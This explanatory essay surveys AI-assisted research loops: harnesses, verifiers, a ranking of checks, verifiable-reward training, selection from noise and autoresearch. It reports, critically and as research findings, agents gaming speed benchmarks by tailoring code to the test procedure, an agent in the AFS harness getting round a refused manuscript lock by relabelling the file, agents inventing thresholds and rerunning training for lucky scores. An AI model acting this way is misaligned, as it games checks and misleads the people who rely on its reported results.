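# Closing the loop in AI-assisted research: harnesses, verification and poorly specified problems

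## What closing the loop means

A research loop is the cycle of proposing an idea, testing it, reading the result and revising the idea. Scientists and engineers have long worked this way, and software built around language models can now run much of the cycle with little help, above all in programming and mathematics. The loop is closed when the system uses the test results to determine its next step. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) used the phrase in this sense in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. For them, the computer had to learn from its results and use what it learnt in the next cycle, which most discovery programs of the time did not do.

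A closed loop can still involve people, who may stock the freezer, choose the topic or approve the next experiment. It can also carry forward a misleading measurement as easily as a sound one, so the fact that a loop is closed is little evidence that its results are good.

### Model, harness, agent, verifier

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. This process can write an essay or a page of code, but it can't run the code. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running code or searching, over many steps toward a goal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the common shorthand "agent = model + harness".

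The harness is the software around the model. When the model writes a request to run a program, the harness runs the program, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) list its other jobs, including choosing what text reaches the model, storing notes, running checks and deciding when the work may stop. Many people still call it a scaffold, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats "harness" as a recent word whose meaning is not yet settled.

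The loop also needs a verifier to decide whether an output is correct or good. The verifier can be a program, a measurement, a person or another model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes it as a part of the harness that checks whether the task was done, rather than relying on the model's claim that it was. In research, the deciding check often happens outside the harness, through a referee's review or a clinical trial.

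Most automated loops cover only part of research. The mathematician Liu divides mathematical work into six stages: discovering conjectures, solving problems, verifying solutions, understanding them, communicating them and applying them. The agents in Liu's notes work on solving and verifying.

### Making a program faster

Suppose an engineer has a program that simulates air flowing round a wing, and wants it to run faster without changing its answers. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 32 tasks of this kind built from scientific software, including a wing simulation. The people who write the task set the goal and specify nearly everything that bears on it: the computation the program must still perform (250 iterations on a mesh of 10,216 elements, with five complete snapshots of the flow), the part of the run that counts toward the time, and the files the agent may edit.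 The agent chooses how to make the program faster. It can rewrite the algorithm, spread the work over several processor cores or change the compiler's settings. Accelerate Bench doesn't guarantee that a good answer exists, unlike an older benchmark, *SWE-fficiency* (2025), which took its 498 tasks from speedups that human programmers had already made.

At any point the agent can call a public test, which rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs, checks the output and reports the running time or the step that failed. The agent can also learn from how long the test takes. One agent's version of a fluid simulation took 11 minutes with the default number of threads and 1.5 seconds with four. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote a multiplication routine, compared the compiled program with the old one and found no difference, because the application was calling a different routine. It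 then moved the change to that routine. This is an ordinary closed loop, in which the agent tries a change, learns that it did nothing, finds out why and tries again.

Progress inside the loop is uneven. Liu and colleagues studied 31 runs in which they could compare successive correct versions. The runs came from five models (three from DeepSeek, plus Grok 4.6 and Hy3) working on an earlier release of the benchmark. Of 70 revisions, 36 improved on the previous version and only 26 set a new best.

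The agent has eight hours to work on the program. A hidden verifier then rebuilds the final version and runs it, typically on four inputs, some of which the agent has never had. The agent's own assessment of its work does not affect the score. If the original program takes *B* seconds and the new one takes *T*, a correct program scores 1 − *T*/*B*. Halving the running time scores 0.5, and a program that is no faster, or gives wrong output, scores zero.

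This task is well specified because people fixed the goal and the test of success before the work started. The final number is still a proxy score, a measurable number used in place of what one cares about. The verifier times the simulation on four inputs, but the engineer wants it to be fast for wings that nobody has designed yet.

In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a better test score did not always mean a better program. They gave 12 slow programs to seven pairings of model and harness, and a few pairings returned implausibly large speedups. In one case, the agent had worked out how the test ran the program and rewrote the code to fit that procedure, which made it very fast on the test but no better in general. In a limited inspection, they found such score gaming most often with GPT-5.5, and also with Kimi-K2.6. Gaming is hard to distinguish from good engineering,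 which includes tuning a program to the workload it will really face, so they judged cases one at a time.

### Explaining why a drug helps only some patients

A doctor or a drug company might ask an agent why a cancer drug helps some patients and not others. This task is open-ended because the question doesn't include a criterion for when it has been answered. Part of the work is deciding what counts as being helped (a smaller tumour or a longer life, for example), which patients and measurements to compare, and whether the answer should be a gene, a mechanism or a rule for choosing whom to treat.

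The agent can compare molecular data from patients who responded with data from those who did not, search the literature and propose an explanation. Statistical results come back quickly, perhaps as quickly as those of the speed test, but they are much weaker evidence. Causaly's *An AI Scientist Is Proven by the Science It Produces*, a software vendor's blog post, illustrates the problem with an invented case. A system finds a pattern of immune activity that is more common among responders, concludes that it predicts who will benefit, supplies a plausible mechanism and recommends selecting patients by it. That conclusion can be wrong even if the data, methods and citations are all right. Patients with the pattern might have done better on any treatment, or on none, and comparing only treated patients cannot rule this out.

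A real case similar to this one shows how long the checking can take. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit AI institute, announced in August that its AutoDiscovery system had searched a large public collection of tumour data for surprising patterns. It flagged unexpectedly strong immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, which makes up roughly 15% of US breast cancers and which doctors had thought a poor target for immunotherapy. Researchers found the same pattern in a second, independent set of patients, and then in laboratory analysis of tumour samples. Each of these checks takes more work than rerunning the software, and together they are decent evidence that the immune activity is real. Finding out whether immunotherapy helps these patients requires treating them and comparing the outcomes, which can take years. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) write in *Cheaper faster drug development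 validated by the repositioning of drugs* that discovering and developing a new drug usually takes more than ten years.

No script can specify in advance when this kind of research is finished. Researchers decide which finding to test on a second dataset, other researchers decide whether the laboratory result justifies a trial, and regulators may eventually decide whether the trial justifies a treatment. Today's assistants often take on a narrower task. Two systems described in *Nature* in May 2026 mostly produced hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that", according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026), and one of them, Google's Co-Scientist, relies on researchers to keep directing it.

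A researcher could turn part of the drug question into a well-specified task by asking the agent for a formula that predicts response in a group of patients whose data it never receives, and a program could score the result. But the researcher would already have chosen the outcome, the patients and the form of the answer, and those choices were the open-ended part of the question.

### Earlier systems came with their own checks

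Automated discovery is much older than language models. In the 1960s, a program called DENDRAL worked out chemical structures from measurements, and later programs recovered scientific laws from data, but people still ran the experiments.

Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales, ran its own experiments. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a 2026 review, dates the first description of its closed-loop design to 2004 and the report of its discoveries to 2009. Adam worked on enzymes that yeast was known to have but whose genes nobody had identified. Its software contained a logical model of yeast metabolism and searched for yeast genes resembling those that make the same enzyme in other organisms. For each candidate, it predicted that a strain lacking the gene would grow differently when fed a particular nutrient. The robot then grew the strains, typically for four days, and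 measured the cloudiness of the cultures as a proxy for growth. Statistical analysis confirmed or refuted the hypothesis, and the result could go back into the model. Sparkes and colleagues report that the software generated 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and that the experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People verified three of those 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

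Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs. As Williams and colleagues describe it, Eve tests a random part of a library of compounds, retests the promising ones, fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, and uses the formula to pick the next batch of 64. The test uses yeast cells that depend on an enzyme from a parasite, grown alongside yeast with the human version of the enzyme. A good compound stops the yeast with the parasite enzyme without harming the other yeast. The search ends when a compound scores high enough and meets other criteria, such as low predicted toxicity. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the yeast is only a stand-in for the parasite's survival inside a patient.

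Automated machine learning developed in the same years. These programs search over learning algorithms, their settings or the design of a neural network, and keep whatever scores best on data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) groups them with the robot scientists because in both, the goal of the search usually came with a way to check it. Automated machine learning needs both because a program that searches by comparing scores cannot start until someone has defined how to calculate them. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) traces AI's successes up to then, from chess to protein folding, to the same approach of picking a problem with a well-defined measure of performance.

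A language model can produce a hypothesis, an analysis plan or a whole manuscript on any subject that people write about, whether or not a test exists to tell good ones from bad. Some designers add such a test. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, run and score every program the model proposes, and theorem-proving agents submit their work to a proof checker. Other designers let the model grade itself, which worked poorly early on. The 2023 paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones.

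Ding and colleagues looked for outside checks in 24 research systems and found few. Nine systems ran closed loops. In seven of those, the loop only re-ran steps mechanically. The developers of an eighth claimed a valid check, but nobody outside had confirmed it. The ninth, which predates language-model agents, had an external check. The sample is small and coding autonomy took a good deal of judgement, but the pattern fits the history.

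### Doing the steps, checking the result, choosing the question

People who argue about whether AI "can do research" are often arguing about different things.

One question is whether the system can carry out the steps. For the slow program, it mostly can. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 512 results from 16 agents. Of these, 472 were programs that still gave correct output, and 346 of those 472 ran at least 1.25 times as fast as the original. For the drug question, agents can also already search the literature, analyse the data and write the code, as Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) points out.

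Closing the loop does not ensure that anyone can tell whether the result is right. The robot Adam predicted that a yeast gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, ran growth experiments with 11 nutrients and confirmed the prediction. Sparkes and colleagues list this as an incorrect conclusion. The gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model of yeast included no such regulation. The gene may do both jobs. Adam had performed every step properly, and repeating the experiment would probably not have helped, because both explanations fit the same growth curves. This problem grows as hypotheses become easier to produce, and Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI now generates them faster than laboratories, trials and peer review can test them.

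A correct answer does not show that the question was the right one. One Accelerate Bench task happens to contain equations with a special structure that allows a much more direct solution method. An agent that notices this achieves a real speedup, but it is of little use to an engineer whose own equations lack that structure. In mathematics, Liu asks colleagues not to prove an uninteresting variant of a famous conjecture and present it as a big advance on the original. A proof checker would rightly accept such a proof.

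The difficulty is worst when nobody has posed a definite question. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) considers agents that search large datasets for anything of interest, and finds that without a specific question, discoveries are hard to rank by importance. The cancer researchers who worked with AutoDiscovery had this problem. Some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. According to Ai2, the system became much more useful once the researchers brought in their own knowledge of the disease.

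## Why some results are cheaper to check than others

Checks differ in how long they take and in how much passing them proves, and the slow ones are not always the most conclusive.

### A ranking of checks

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check. A check ranks higher if passing it guarantees more about the claim and if it is harder for an agent to pass without being right.

| Rank | Check | Example | How a wrong claim can still pass |
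|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Lean accepts the proof of a theorem | The formal statement differs from the theorem people had in mind |
| 2 | Executable test | A fitted equation predicts held-out measurements | The right numbers come from the wrong mechanism |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | A robotic laboratory makes a thin film and measures its conductivity | The measured property is not the one that matters |
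| 4 | Citation of sources | A literature review links each claim to a paper | The paper is real but the conclusion does not follow |
| 5 | Proxy score or trained scoring model | A model trained to grade answers approves one | The agent has learnt what the grader rewards |
| 6 | Human expert | A scientist reads the analysis | A persuasive write-up misleads the scientist |
| 7 | Agreement among agents | Several agents debate and reach a consensus | They share the same mistake |
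| 8 | The model's own opinion | A model grades its own report | Models tend to favour their own work, and longer answers |

Lean is a proof assistant. People or agents write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step. Each check takes little computation, and clever wording can't make the program accept an invalid proof. Most of science can't use this method. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito et al., 2025) points out that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms to prove things from. Even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

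A check's rank doesn't determine how long it takes. Physical measurement ranks third, but the robot Adam typically needed four days to grow its yeast cultures, while a model can assess a result in seconds. A loop that has to run thousands of times needs a fast check, and outside mathematics and code, most fast checks are weak.

The middle of the ranking is debatable. Ding and colleagues favour checks that are automatic and hard for the agent to influence, so they rank human experts below trained scoring models. But a good referee can notice that an experiment answers the wrong question, which a scoring model may well miss.

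*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses a simpler order: proof checkers, running code, trained judges, and last the model's own confidence. Across 1,250 papers, it finds the most convincing self-improvement where the checks are strongest, though it calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It also describes the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without an outside check, new information per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in round three raised it again.

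The ranking applies to individual claims, and one system usually makes several kinds. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules telescope observations. Follow-up observations test its choice of where to look, but nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of a spectrum, so successful scheduling is no reason to trust the interpretation.

### What the prompt leaves out

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, explains the differences between tasks by how far the prompt determines the answer. Call the prompt *X* and the target output *Y*. The entropy H(*Y*) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and the mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) measures how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The task's reliability ceiling is the ratio

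*R* = I(*X*; *Y*) / H(*Y*).

If *R* is 1, the prompt settles the output completely. If it is lower, some of what matters is missing from the prompt, and a bigger model can't make up for that. Majumdar splits the shortfall, 1 − *R*, into a resolvable part δr, which someone could remove by supplying more information, and a subjective part δu, which depends on who is judging. This gives three classes of task:

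- **Fully verifiable** (δr = 0, δu = 0): the prompt determines the answer, as in arithmetic, formal proof or code with a complete specification.
- **Ideally verifiable** (δr > 0, δu = 0): the answer is definite, but the prompt lacks something needed to reach it, as in medical diagnosis before all the tests are back.
- **Unverifiable** (δu > 0): people with all the facts could still disagree about what is correct, as in creative writing or open-ended advice.

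For code, the program's behaviour has to match, not its text, since many differently written programs can pass the same tests. By these definitions, the question of whether immunotherapy lengthens the lives of patients with lobular breast cancer is ideally verifiable, because a trial could supply the missing information. But whether a longer life matters more than fewer side effects is partly subjective.

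"Verifiable" here means that the answer is determined, even if nobody can check it efficiently. Majumdar compares the three classes to P (problems a computer can solve quickly), NP (problems whose solutions it can check quickly, given suitable evidence) and problems with no efficient check. The comparison is an analogy, not a formal equivalence, because a prompt can determine an answer that no computer could find in a reasonable time. For example, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody has the computing power to work it out.

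Nobody can observe the reliability ceiling directly either, as Majumdar acknowledges. Top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, whereas top scores on mathematics benchmarks, where they have levelled off, are close to it. This fits the theory, but unreliable grading of writing could produce the same pattern.

A quick check is most useful when a model can try many times. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 attempts, and a reliable checker can pick it out. Without a checker, a common fallback is to take the most frequent answer, which could easily be wrong. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that extra attempts at mathematics and programming problems kept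 producing correct solutions that majority voting failed to select.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Checks that take little effort also affect what a model can do before anyone puts it in a loop. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn more reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward by checking the answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

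Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a simple version on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model:

1. They took 5,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The model wrote one solution to each of 1,024 problems and marked its final answer.
3. A program compared each final answer with the known one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm compared each reward with an estimate of what the model would normally earn. It made the tokens in better-than-expected solutions more likely and those in worse ones less likely, with a limit on how far each update could go.
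5. They repeated the process for 60 rounds, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

The model's accuracy on a standard set of 500 test problems rose from 71.6% to 79.8%.

In symbols, RLVR looks for the model π that maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to problem *x*, and the second term penalises drifting away from the original model π₀. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Yin and colleagues set it to zero.

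This method needs many checks, so it suits mathematics and coding, where each check is quick. The run above used about 61,000 checks. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, and running a short program takes little more. If each check were a four-day growth experiment, the 60 rounds would take 240 days, even with all 1,024 cultures in a round growing at once. Mathematics and programming also have large stocks of problems with answers or tests already written. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. It notes that RLVR avoids the errors of a trained reward model, though a wrong answer can still pass a weak test, as happened when agents gamed speed tests.

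Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the final answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that RLVR does not generally make a model's written reasoning easier to verify, or make its answer depend more on that reasoning. The exceptions were tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. This is a serious limitation for science, where the goal is often an explanation.

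Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Cornelio and colleagues cite experiments in which random rewards, and even rewards that penalised correct answers, improved some models' scores, which suggests that part of the gain came from abilities the models already had. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, review studies in which the original model largely caught up with the trained one when both had the same number of attempts, and others, with longer or differently designed training, in which it did not. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR does teach new abilities, because training on simple steps lets a model build chains of reasoning it could not produce before.

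### Whether the gains carry over

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on checkable problems also helps on problems whose answers no program can check. They compared it with training on ordinary conversation, where a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences) scored the responses. General-Reasoner-4B is an existing model that its developers trained on checkable questions from many subjects, using 46 times as many prompts.

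| Training of the 4B model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner-4B | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

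The gains carried over only partly. Training on mathematics made the model much better at coding and conversation, but training on far more checkable data, from more subjects, left conversation at about the same level. Training on conversation improved conversation much more, and the resulting model was nearly as good at mathematics as the one trained on it. The pattern held for the other model sizes and reward models tested. However, all the models were small, and another language model judged the conversations. That judge may share some preferences with the reward model, which would inflate the results in the last row.

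Tu and colleagues found that models trained to reason left far fewer factual questions unanswered, even when their accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered in its ordinary version and 63 after reasoning-focused reinforcement learning, while accuracy on the questions both versions attempted went from 17.4% to 17.1%. With DeepSeek's models, unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81, but accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. Training Qwen to imitate worked examples of reasoning had much the same effect as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A research agent that behaved this way would report a finding when it should say that the data can't settle the question.

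Neither experiment tested research itself. Better conversation is weak evidence that a model will choose better hypotheses or notice a confounded comparison.

### When most of what passes is wrong

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 hypotheses, of which one in 100 is true, and a check passes 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The check then passes 95 of the 100 true hypotheses and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 16% of the 590 that pass are true.

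If the 590 survivors go through a second check with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 90 true hypotheses and 25 false ones pass. About 78% of the hypotheses that pass both checks are therefore true. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a passing hypothesis is true by 95/5, or 19, taking them from 1:99 to 19:99 and then to 361:99. A second check that repeats the first one's errors passes the same 590 hypotheses, so the share that are true stays at 16%. Real checks usually fall between these two cases.

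Asking a model to review its own work is therefore often a poor second check. Chen and colleagues describe self-confirming loops, in which the generator and the judge share weights and so tend to share errors. They cite Tan and colleagues, who showed that rewards tied to a model's confidence reinforce its most confident mistakes. Repeating Adam's growth experiment on the gene YIL033C would have had a similar weakness. The laboratory analysis of lobular tumours was more useful because it could fail in different ways from a database search.

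The false-pass rate has the greatest effect on these results. If the first check passed every true hypothesis instead of 95%, the share of survivors that are true would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it passed only one false hypothesis in 10,000, the share would be about 99%. A proof checker is valuable largely because its false-pass rate is close to zero, provided the formal statement is the right one. Where no such check exists, it makes sense to run the less demanding check first, so that the more demanding one is needed for only 590 candidates instead of 10,000.

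Producing more hypotheses of the same quality doesn't change these percentages, but it creates more work to check them all. In mathematics, the volume is already rising. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics listings of the preprint server arXiv from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than a year earlier and about 12% more than trends in other fields would suggest. They think AI is the likely reason, but their comparison can't establish the cause.

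### The best of many worthless results

A loop that tries many candidates and keeps the best-scoring one also has to deal with selection from noise. Suppose *N* changes to a program's design all do nothing, and each measured gain is pure noise, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that a single result falls below *z*. If the results are independent, all *N* of them fall below *z* with probability Φ(*z*)^*N*. Setting this to one half gives the midpoint, the value that the best result is equally likely to fall above or below:

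Φ(*z*) = (1/2)^(1/*N*).

For 10 candidates, the right-hand side is 0.933, and a normal table gives *z* ≈ 1.5. For 50 candidates it is 0.986 (*z* ≈ 2.2), and for 1,000 it is 0.9993 (*z* ≈ 3.2). The expected best is slightly higher than the midpoint in each case, at 1.54, 2.25 and 3.24, because very lucky results pull the average up.

If the noise in a benchmark score has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 1,000 useless changes will show a gain of about 3.2 points on average. A single gain of more than two standard deviations would usually look convincing, but testing 50 useless changes produces at least one about 68% of the time. The expected gain of the best change grows slowly with the number of changes *N*, no faster than √(2 ln *N*), and it is smaller when the changes are close variations of each other, because their noise is then similar.

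The usual remedy is to test the winner once on held-out data. A useless candidate has an expected gain of zero there, since its earlier luck doesn't carry over. But if the loop then uses held-out scores to pick a new winner, that data becomes part of the selection. Traders have developed corrections for the number of rules tried. Some agents have exploited noise by rerunning training until they got a good score. A reader who sees only the winner needs to know how many candidates lost. Ding and colleagues' audit of research systems covers disclosure of how results were selected.

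How much a large search helps depends on how reliable the check is. If a proof checker tests every attempt at a theorem, making a thousand attempts improves the odds of finding a real proof. A search of the same size on a noisy benchmark may also find a real improvement, but the best score will overstate it.

### Choosing what to check

Everything so far assumes that someone has already decided what to test. Chen and colleagues argue that a ranking of checks therefore explains only part of why directing research is hard. They separate judging a proposed question from coming up with one. Judging is itself a checking problem, and we can measure how well models do it. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Twelve leading models were generally too optimistic about whether these proposals were sound. Coming up with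 questions, and noticing when an old one is no longer worth pursuing, has to happen before any check can start. Even with an accurate verifier, a loop can therefore keep improving its answer to a question that should have been dropped.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, make a related argument about new concepts, which they call the verifier gap. No test available when physicists introduced entropy could have measured its full value, because the concept proved its worth through later theories and technologies that people could not have described without it. Cao and Yang distinguish this from slow checking, as with a drug candidate that may need years of trials but for which researchers can define success beforehand.

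This reasoning seems right, but the line between a slow check and a missing one is less clear than Cao and Yang make it. Scientists did eventually find entropy useful, so in hindsight it looks like a case of very slow checking. Someone could also ask agents to predict which questions other researchers will build on, and score the predictions years later. This would be a check of sorts, though it would favour fashionable topics.

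The argument also leaves open how good agents are at posing questions. Ding and colleagues describe theorem-proving systems that invent their own conjectures and use the proof checker to select problems of suitable difficulty. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions. In both cases, people supplied the formal language and the test of success. A difficult conjecture also may not be interesting. Cao and Yang cite analyses finding that language models' research ideas tend to combine existing ones. These analyses are better evidence of a limitation than Cao and Yang's thought experiment about whether a model that had never seen mathematics could invent the idea of number.

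### How much work stays with people

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much human effort a task needs as it gets bigger. The task consists of *E* decisions. A share ν of them is novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants and the person has to specify it. People also spend effort on verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work, at average costs per decision of *c*v, *c*c and *c*d. Total human effort is then

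*H* = (ν + *c*v + *c*c + *c*d) · *E*.

If a tenth of the decisions are novel and the other terms add up to another tenth, a task of 1,000 decisions takes 200 units of human effort and a task of 2,000 takes 400. Better agents can greatly reduce the numbers in brackets, but doubling the task still doubles the human effort. Liang concludes that this effort grows in proportion to the task unless all four numbers reach zero, in which case it stops growing.

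Liang admits that the straight line is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows from the model's assumptions. The simulations produce the same line for the same reason. The model assumes that decisions are roughly independent, that a constant share of them are novel, and that people must inspect a constant share of the output. It also assumes that the person knows what they want at the start and that the agent learns nothing during the task.

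Several of these assumptions look doubtful for research loops. One high-level instruction can settle many later decisions. A program can also do most of the checking. For a speed task, a person can write the test once and leave the agent to work for eight hours. Agents may also learn a person's preferences from corrections earlier in the task. If the chance that the *t*-th decision is novel is 1/*t*, a task of 1,000 decisions needs about 7.5 specifications and one of 2,000 needs about 8.2. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system showed it. Exploratory research may need more human effort than the model accounts for, since people often work out what they want by reacting to results.

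Liang's evidence comes mostly from tools of early to mid-2025. In a trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, across 246 tasks in software they knew well. On two coding benchmarks, agents solved 65–75% of the mostly routine problems in SWE-bench Verified and 19–21% of the larger problems in SWE-EVO. These results fit the idea that unfamiliar work is harder to hand over, but coding agents have improved greatly since then. None of the studies measured how human hours grow with the length of a task, so they also don't test whether that growth is linear. A direct test would vary task length while keeping the share of novel decisions fixed, and record the time people spend instructing the agent, checking its work and correcting it.

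## How research harnesses are built and what they add

An agent's harness partly determines how much work people must do to instruct the agent and check its results. Most research harnesses combine the same few parts, and developers often add a part after seeing an agent fail without it.

### The parts and the failures they prevent

| Part | What it does | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
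| Task statement | Fixes the goal, the starting point, the score and what the agent may change | The agent solves an easier problem or changes the measurement |
| Tools and sandbox | Let the agent run code, with limited access to files and the network | The agent guesses results it could compute, or edits files it should leave alone |
| Context handling | Selects the text that the model receives at each step | Early findings drop out as the record grows |
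| Memory | Stores results and lessons outside the conversation | Agents repeat experiments that have already failed |
| Search over alternatives | Keeps several candidates and picks which to develop | The loop gets stuck making small improvements to its first idea |
| Budget | Limits time, computation or attempts | A candidate wins only because it used more resources |
| Separate reviewer | Has another agent inspect the work | The agent approves its own mistakes |
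| Stopping rule | Defines when the work is finished | The agent stops early, or continues until it gets a result it can report |
| Record of claims | Links each claim to the data behind it | The write-up overstates the results and nobody can trace how |

Writing the task statement can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs. They spent many months refining their goals and constraints because much of what they needed to specify became clear only as results came in.

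Agents don't always follow written rules. IdeaHorizon's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes AFS (Agent for Science), a harness for projects that run for tens of hours, and compares three ways of imposing a rule. Stating the rule in the prompt worked worst. In one project, the harness refused to lock a manuscript as final, so the agent saved it again with a label that marked it as locked. Checking after the run is a little better, but too late to undo anything. The most reliable method is to make the violation impossible. In AFS, an experiment can't start until the agent has locked a plan that states what would count as an answer. The agent that runs the experiment can't decide what the result means for the hypothesis, so another agent does that.

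Strict rules can backfire. One check in AFS required a numerical threshold for rejecting each hypothesis. For a historical topic with nothing to measure, the agent made up thresholds, under which a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. Another set of checks stopped runs that failed them, and 87% of the stopped runs never recovered. These cases are good evidence that the failures happen, but IdeaHorizon draws on 35 of its own projects and reports no benchmark, so it doesn't show that AFS produces better research than other harnesses.

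### Autoresearch: one file and one score

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a very small harness for improving the script that trains a language model. Fortune (2026) reports that one analyst named its design "the Karpathy Loop": a single file the agent can edit, a single number to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. The number is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better. Garry's List points out that this measure does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so different designs can be compared fairly.

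*Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, sets out the loop. In simplified form:

```
best = score of the original train.py
repeat until told to stop:
    read the instructions and earlier results
    edit train.py to try one idea, and commit the edit
    run train.py for five minutes, saving its output    # A
    new = the score printed in that output              # B
    if new < best:                                      # C
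        keep the edit; best = new
    else:
        restore the previous version
    record the result
```

A misleading score could enter at any of the three marked lines. At A, the run lasts only five minutes, so the loop favours changes that help early in training, which may not help in a longer run. At B, the harness reads the score from the output of train.py, the file that the agent edits. The scoring function is in a separate file that the agent must leave alone, but train.py calls it and prints the result, so a faulty edit could print a false number. At C, any improvement counts, however small, and every run uses the same validation text, so the loop can keep useless edits that scored better by chance.

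At least some of the gains were real, since they also appeared in a test much longer than five minutes. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the combined edits cut the time Karpathy's nanochat project needs to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

An agent isn't necessarily the best way to run this search, though. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on Karpathy's task, each given 24 hours of training time and run three times. Some were classical optimisers, which use earlier scores to choose the next settings without a language model. These could change only 14 settings, while the code-editing agent could rewrite the script.

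| Method | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original script | 0.991 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9910 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical optimiser | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Centaur combines a language model with a classical optimiser, CMA-ES. The optimiser keeps a running estimate of which settings look best, how widely to search around them and which settings tend to change together. On 30% of trials, the language model receives this estimate and can replace the optimiser's proposal with its own. With the optimiser's help, a tiny model did as well as Opus 4.6 did when editing the code freely.

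The middle scores are too close to rank, since repeated runs of TPE and of the Opus agent varied by 0.002 to 0.003. The out-of-memory failures are more informative because they show how badly some language models kept track of the search. Two methods based on Qwen3.5-27B chose settings that ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, compared with 56% for random search, even though the models' prompts included the earlier failures. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may track a long search better.

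### AlphaEvolve: a population of programs

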